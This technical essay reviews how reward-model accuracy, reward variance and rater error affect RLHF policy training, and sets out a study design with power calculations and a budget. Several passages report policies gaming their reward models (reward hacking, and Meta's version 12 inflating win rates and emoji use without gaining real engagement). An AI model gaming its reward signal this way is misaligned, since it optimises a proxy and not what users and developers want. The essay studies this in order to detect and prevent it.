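*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains more clearly how an accurate reward model can fail. The paper studies reward variance, which measures how much rewards vary among the responses a policy is likely to write to a prompt.

The core of their argument works with only two responses. Suppose a policy writes egg answer B with probability p = σ(θ) and answer A the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ to raise the average reward:

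average reward = p × r(B) + (1 − p) × r(A)

slope with respect to θ = p(1 − p) × [r(B) − r(A)]

reward variance = p(1 − p) × [r(B) − r(A)]²

The slope determines how far each training step moves the policy. It can be small for two reasons:

| Reward gap | Chance that the policy writes B | Slope | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 0.0079 | 0.0063 |

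In the second row, the reward model barely separates the answers. In the third row, it separates them well, but the policy writes B so rarely that it has little chance to learn from the difference. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly.

For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because training can take longer than the minimum.

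They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower by any factor at improving the policy than a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only needs to score one excellent response far above the rest. The policy then learns to write that response, and the ranking of the others hardly matters.

To test the theory, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label training pairs. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of pairs: those written by the policy they were about to train, and those from UltraFeedback, which other models had written. For a sixth, they took the true reward and compressed the differences between responses without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring their variance:

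| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's pairs for 100% of prompts | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% of prompts | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% of prompts | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% of prompts | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% of prompts | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect order, compressed rewards | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
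| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Each reward model was used to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in three separate runs. The compressed reward model had perfect accuracy, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

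The last of the five learned reward models was the most accurate on existing responses, at 76.2%, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked it. But it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses and had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues report that reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on existing responses but not on the policy's own.

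After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward, while accuracy averaged over both kinds of response had a correlation of −0.40. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had deliberately given the perfectly accurate one low reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

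High variance does not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench result (65.4) had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it raised its own score the most, but without a matching rise in the true reward. The policies in these experiments had at most about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

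Meta's engineers apply a related idea in production by preferring training prompts for which the reward model's scores vary widely across the policy's responses. They had found that choosing prompts with low average scores over-represented romance and other role-play fourfold. They don't report a separate test of how the new rule affected users.

### Selecting responses and training on them

Flat rewards do no harm in best-of-n selection, because it picks the top-ranked response even if that response's reward is only 0.01 higher than the next. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-n.

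*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of the two uses. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores about 25%. For the best-of-n test, an 8-billion-parameter policy generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, covering maths, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt.

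The reward models' average scores on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same pattern for code and maths with a 13-billion-parameter policy. A correlation of 0.87 means the benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in response quality among very different reward models. The correlation is weaker evidence about two reward models that differ by a point or two, as those trained on different feedback formats often do.

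Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests, and DPO on similar preference data had raised it to 60.3. Policies trained with very weak reward models did worse, but PPO roughly matched the DPO result with every suitable reward model whose accuracy on the new benchmark was between 49.8 and 68.5. Higher accuracy within that range made little difference to the policy.

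Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different versions of Llama, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy's starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

Meta's results also favour a close match between the training prompts and the latest model's conversations. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's conversations or older versions' conversations. Training on the newer prompts gave 10.6% more engagement per active user. The choice of algorithm can matter as much, as it did for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 policies. If two feedback formats produce equally good policies, the cause may be the training setup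 and not the ratings.

### Version 12 of Meta's chatbot

Over-optimisation is hard to see in ordinary use because developers rarely have a measure of true quality that is independent of the reward model. Meta had one from seven-day tests that compared each new version of its characters with the existing version on randomly assigned users. It measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them if they used them at all).

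Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. On prompts from user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. But version 12 barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%.

Version 12's win rate on prompts from internal testers had been only 43.7%, a warning that the policy may have learned to score well with the reward model on one kind of conversation. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions. For the next three versions, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and engagement rose again. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aims for about 60%.

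That limit is based mainly on one failure among eight public launches, so it may not suit other products. A high win rate can also mean that the policy has improved. The gap between the two sets of prompts is probably the more useful signal, because a real improvement should show up on both.

Better ratings would not have fixed every problem with the policy. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the conversation history, since policies tend to copy the style of earlier turns.

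### Mouse movements and eye tracking

Another way to improve a reward model is to give it more information about each rater. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (June 2026) recorded where people moved the mouse and, through a webcam, where they looked while reading chatbot responses. They collected 1,336 question-and-answer tasks from 59 paid workers, who compared two responses side by side in 695 of the tasks.

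The researchers trained reward models to predict which response a worker had chosen. They then used the predictions as preference labels to train eight small language models with a form of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored each model's answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10, before and after this training:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
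| Reward model using text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Reward model using text, mouse and gaze | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Simpler model using gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Simpler model using mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Simpler model using mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Extra signals made every reward model more accurate, but the order of the policies' gains didn't match the order of the reward models' accuracy. The policy trained with the most accurate reward model gained 0.19, which isn't clearly more than the 0.12 from the text model, since each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The abstract pairs the rise in accuracy to 64% with a near-tripling of the gain, but the near-tripling came from the mouse model, which was 62.7% accurate.

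The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the researchers used all the data, including the test sessions, to choose the 50 most useful features. Without that selection, the model using mouse and gaze was right 60.7% of the time.

Perhaps most surprisingly, the workers' own choices gave one of the smallest gains, although the reward models were trained only to predict those choices. Chang and colleagues suggest that confidence explains this. A reward model's prediction comes with a probability, so training could emphasise the clearer cases, whereas a worker's choice doesn't show how strong the preference was. But they also used a different loss for the workers' choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

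A small human check covered 30 questions and one of the eight language models, with two workers rating each response. The ratings favoured the model trained with mouse and gaze signals, which had gained 0.38 points overall. The equivalent change for the text model is −0.41 in one of the paper's tables and −0.05 in another. The check didn't include the mouse model that had done best.

These reward models also need a person to read each response before they can score it, so they can label existing pairs for DPO but can't score the many new responses that reinforcement learning generates.

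### What random rater error might do to a policy

Random errors by raters shrink the differences between rewards but can leave the same response ranked first, as the label-flipping experiments suggested. If smaller differences slow reinforcement learning, noisy raters could harm a policy even when the reward model's accuracy looks normal.

This is an inference. Its two halves have separate support, from the label-flipping experiments and from Razin's, but no published study seems to have varied only the random error, measured the reward variance and then trained policies. Razin and colleagues also put all their rewards on the same scale, so their results concern flatness that remains after rescaling. Whether rater error leaves any depends on where the mistakes fall:

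| True reward gap | Gap after 20% of all labels flip | Gap if half the raters guess, on close pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (close pair) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 5 (obvious pair) | 1.36 | 5 |

When flips are spread over all pairs, the reward gap shrinks more for obvious pairs than for close ones. If the developer then rescales the rewards, close pairs stand out more than they did before, so this kind of error shouldn't slow training much. When raters guess only on close pairs, the gap for those pairs falls from 20% of the gap for obvious pairs to 9%, and rescaling can't restore that ratio. This second kind of error is closer to how people make mistakes, and it is also more likely to matter, because a policy's responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality.

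Flat rewards can weaken the final policy as well as slow its training. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often and β is 0.2. If their rewards differ by 1, ideal training leaves the worse response with a probability below 1%, but if they differ by 0.47, that probability is about 9%.

If the inference is right, the same rater error should affect the three ways of using preferences differently:

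| Method | Expected effect if the error leaves the order unchanged |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None, because only the order matters |
| Reinforcement learning | Slower progress, and a final policy closer to the reference model |
| DPO | A smaller change in the policy, but no stalling from low reward variance |

In DPO, the noise affects the policy directly. When β is 0.1, the best-fitting difference between the two log-ratios falls from 10 to 4.7 for the close pair. DPO learns from fixed pairs instead of sampling new responses, so Razin's result on training time doesn't apply. The researchers leave open which properties matter for such methods. A lower β would partly offset the flatness in both DPO and reinforcement learning, but it would also let the policy exploit the reward model's other mistakes more.

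One result from Meta hints that reinforcement learning depends more on the size of rewards than DPO does. Starting from the same model and data, GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave 1.5% more engagement breadth than a version of DPO that trains on newly generated responses. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the responses to a prompt. If they are right, flattening those scores would harm GRPO more than DPO, which only needs to know which response won.

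Malik and colleagues found a plateau where reward models of very different accuracy trained equally good policies. This may be weaker evidence against the inference than it seems, because they reported the best version of each policy saved during training, after trying various settings. Their comparison wouldn't have shown whether some reward models took longer to bring their policies to that level.

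With a limited number of labels, random error will also put some responses in the wrong order, which would make best-of-n perform worse too. Shared errors also change the order, so they would affect the responses users see under all three methods.

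## How to test a format all the way to the policy

Suppose raters agree more when they choose between two responses than when they score them. To find out whether the extra agreement helps, a developer has to train one policy on each kind of label and see which policy people prefer. Bansal and colleagues nearly did this but trained their reward models on AI labels, while Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had every annotator use both formats. A fairer test needs new human labels and several extra controls.

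### Collecting the labels

The developer starts with one list of prompts in random order, each with two responses, and randomly assigns raters either to choose between the two responses or to score each one. Nobody does both, so answers in one format can't influence answers in the other. In the scoring group, the same person scores both responses to a prompt, but not one right after the other.

Both groups work down the list until the developer has spent the same amount on each, including the cost of training raters and of any labels it later discards. If choosing is quicker than scoring, the group that chooses will get further down the list. That is an advantage of the format, and matching the number of labels would hide it. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for their AI scores and $600 for their AI choices. After they dropped the ties, the two training sets were almost the same size, but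 the choices had cost four times as much.

The developer should also randomize the order of the two responses. NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have favoured whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Random order prevents stronger models from systematically appearing second, so the developer can measure how much annotators favour the response they read last.

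A few hundred pairs should go to several raters in each group so that the developer can measure agreement. The rest need only one rating each.

### Training and testing the reward models

Each format needs a loss that uses everything it records, such as regression for scores or soft targets for choices with ties. The developer should try the same number of training settings for both formats and pick the best setting for each using held-out labels, not the final test.

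Each format needs more than one training run, because the result depends partly on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the data. Each run should also use a different random sample of the raters, because changing the seed alone doesn't show how much the result depends on who rated the pairs.

The developer then tests all the reward models on the same new pairs, using labels from neither format. Some pairs can have answer keys. For the others, several experts check the claims in both responses and agree on a verdict, since a single expert's labels can hide a real improvement. The developer keeps close pairs in the test, and some of the responses should come from the policy it is about to train.

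Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two models on the same items. It uses only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other doesn't:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the model trained on choices is the only one right on 110 (b), and the model trained on scores is the only one right on 80 (c). Then χ² is 30²/190, or about 4.7. This is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the 3-point lead is significant.

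### Training and judging the policies

The developer uses each set of reward models to train the same starting policy on the same prompts. They should use at least two methods, such as best-of-n and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, because a format may help with one but not the other.

Differences in reward scale can make the comparison unfair in reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, NVIDIA's best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, while its regression models' rewards typically fall between 0 and 4. With the same β, the KL penalty would constrain a policy trained on the narrower range much more. The developer can adjust β until both policies have moved equally far from the reference model.

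New raters then compare the two policies' responses to new prompts without knowing which policy produced each one. Some raters choose the better response and others score each response, because the winner can depend on the evaluation format. For longer conversations, Nie and colleagues continue from a randomly chosen response, regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that the conversation history doesn't favour either model.

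Comparing the policies directly also saves money. Detecting the same lead by comparing each policy with a third model of similar quality would take about four times as many judgments, because the developer would have to estimate two win rates, each with its own error.

### Matching the agreement

A policy trained on choices may do better than one trained on scores for reasons other than higher agreement. To check, the developer can add random mistakes to the choices until agreement is no higher than it is for scores, then train again.

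Both formats need the same measure of agreement, so the developer converts each rater's two scores into a winner and breaks ties at random, for this calculation only. Reversing a share f of the choices at random multiplies their kappa by (1 − 2f)², so the share to reverse is:

f = (1 − √(lower kappa / higher kappa)) / 2

If raters agree on 77% of choices and 72% of converted scores, the kappas are 0.54 and 0.44, and f is about 0.05, so reversing one choice in 20 removes the choices' advantage in agreement. If scores had the higher agreement, the developer would instead swap the two scores a rater gave to a pair.

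This produces three kinds of policy, trained on choices, degraded choices and scores. Comparing the policies trained on choices and degraded choices shows the effect of the extra agreement. Comparing those trained on degraded choices and scores shows the effect of all other differences between the formats, including any extra labels bought with the same money. Training again on only the pairs that both groups rated would remove the effect of those extra labels.

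Real mistakes tend to occur on close pairs, so the developer should repeat the test with most of the reversals on those pairs. Neither version of the test removes errors that raters share, so labels with equal agreement may still differ in accuracy.

### Reading the results

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Choices beat scores and degraded choices, and degraded choices match scores | The gain came from less random error |
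| Choices and degraded choices both beat scores by about the same amount | The format helps for a reason other than agreement |
| All three policies are equally good | The extra agreement is worth little with this much data |
| Choices lose to scores despite higher agreement | Raters share an error, or the format discards useful information |
| Choices give a more accurate reward model but no better policy | The gain is lost in policy training |
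| Choices win with best-of-n but not with reinforcement learning | The order of the rewards improved, but their sizes or the training setup caused problems |
| Each policy wins when judges use its own format | The formats reward different qualities, so neither is better overall |

To show that two policies are about equal, the developer needs a narrow confidence interval around a 50% win rate, not just a result that isn't significant. An interval from 48% to 52% takes about 2,400 comparisons. The developer also has to compare choices with degraded choices directly, because even if choices beat scores significantly and degraded choices don't, the difference between the two kinds of choices may not be significant.

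### How many comparisons to collect

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, with a true win rate of p, the developer needs:

comparisons = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Power with 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 14% |
| 53% | 2,180 | 27% |
| 55% | 780 | 61% |
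| 60% | 194 | 99% |

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 500 comparisons, a win rate must reach 54.4% to be statistically significant. If the true rate is 52%, any significant result in the right direction will show at least twice the true lead over 50%.

For this reason, many published differences are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaled DPO is the best of three versions, but the three scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, each with a standard error of about 1.7. Confirming their regression model's 0.3-point lead over scaled Bradley-Terry on RewardBench would take about 44,000 pairs, even if the two models disagreed on only 5% of them.

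Human evaluations are often even smaller. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons based on rating scales in papers from a 2019 conference, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. They estimate that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the scale or more, given typical variation between raters. For summarisation, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that when two systems differ by 1 to 2 points, 100 items give a power of only about 0.20 and 500 items give about 0.50.

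The numbers in the table assume that every comparison is independent. In practice, one rater's judgments tend to resemble each other, which multiplies the number needed by:

1 + (judgments per rater − 1) × correlation between them

If each rater makes 30 comparisons and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 780 to about 1,900. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also finds that researchers need a larger budget once they account for how each rater behaves across items.

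As with training labels, extra judgments should usually go to new prompts rather than repeat ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But the best split depends on the measure. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items worked better for counting wins, but more ratings per item worked better for measuring average error.

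Results also vary between training runs, and more comparisons don't reduce that variation. Suppose the developer pairs each run on choices with a run on scores, and the true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three pairs, the average lead must be about 7.5 points to be significant, even with unlimited comparisons. With five pairs it must be about 3.7 points, and with ten pairs about 2.1.

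Since no single formula covers all of this, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The developer assumes a true difference and realistic variation between raters and items, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used a similar simulation to plan a study of 24 systems. The simulation indicated that the study needed at least 80 participants making 30 comparisons each, and the final study had 106.

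### Signs of a flawed test

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Test labels collected in one of the two formats | The winner changes when people relabel the test in the other format |
| Filtering the labels of one format only | The formats have similar agreement before filtering and very different agreement afterwards |
| Unequal data | The lead shrinks when both formats have the same budget |
| One seed | A second run changes the lead by as much as the lead itself |
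| An AI judge with its own biases | Human judges don't find the same lead, or it disappears among responses of equal length |
| Choosing saved versions of a model on the final test | The lead shrinks on new prompts |
| Different reward scales | One policy has moved much further from the reference model |

NVIDIA's results include an example of test labels favouring one model. On the difficult chat tasks in RewardBench, NVIDIA's best reward model was within 2.2 points of a rival from Skywork wherever people had supplied the correct answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind where GPT-4 had supplied them. Wang and colleagues suspect the larger gap arose because the rival's training data included GPT-4's judgments.

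### A budget for a small team

Suppose a small team wants to run this test with an 8-billion-parameter model. It pays raters $18 an hour, as Bansal and colleagues did. That study spent $1,000 on 2,000 choices and 4,000 scores, or about 33 seconds per judgment if all the money went on wages. Its responses were short, so the team allows more time. A choice takes 60 seconds and costs $0.30, and scoring two responses takes 80 seconds and costs $0.40.

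Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight GPUs. They report that training took 8 hours as a Bradley-Terry reward model, 24 hours as a regression model and 64 hours as a policy with REINFORCE. If training time is proportional to model size, the smaller model needs about a ninth as long. Five runs for each of the three sets of labels then take about 135 machine-hours, or $2,700 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. The team doubles this to allow for trying different settings.

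| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5,000 choices for training | $1,500 |
| Scores for 3,750 pairs | $1,500 |
| 800 test pairs, half with answer keys and half judged by three experts at $3 each | $3,600 |
| Three comparisons between policies, under two training methods, with 800 prompts each, judged in both formats | $3,360 |
| Computing | $5,400 |
| **Total** | **$15,360** |

If training runs barely vary and each rater judges only a few prompts, 800 comparisons are enough to detect a 55% win rate. If the runs vary by 3 points, as in the earlier example, the team can reliably detect only a win rate of about 58% or higher. On the test pairs, the team can detect a difference of about 4.4 points in reward-model accuracy, assuming that exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the pairs.

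Reversing one choice in 20 will probably have a smaller effect than that. For about $1,400 more, the team could train another five policies with 30% of the choices reversed at random and compare them with the originals. This requires no new training labels. If even that much error doesn't make the policies noticeably worse, a five-point rise in agreement is unlikely to make them noticeably better with this much data.
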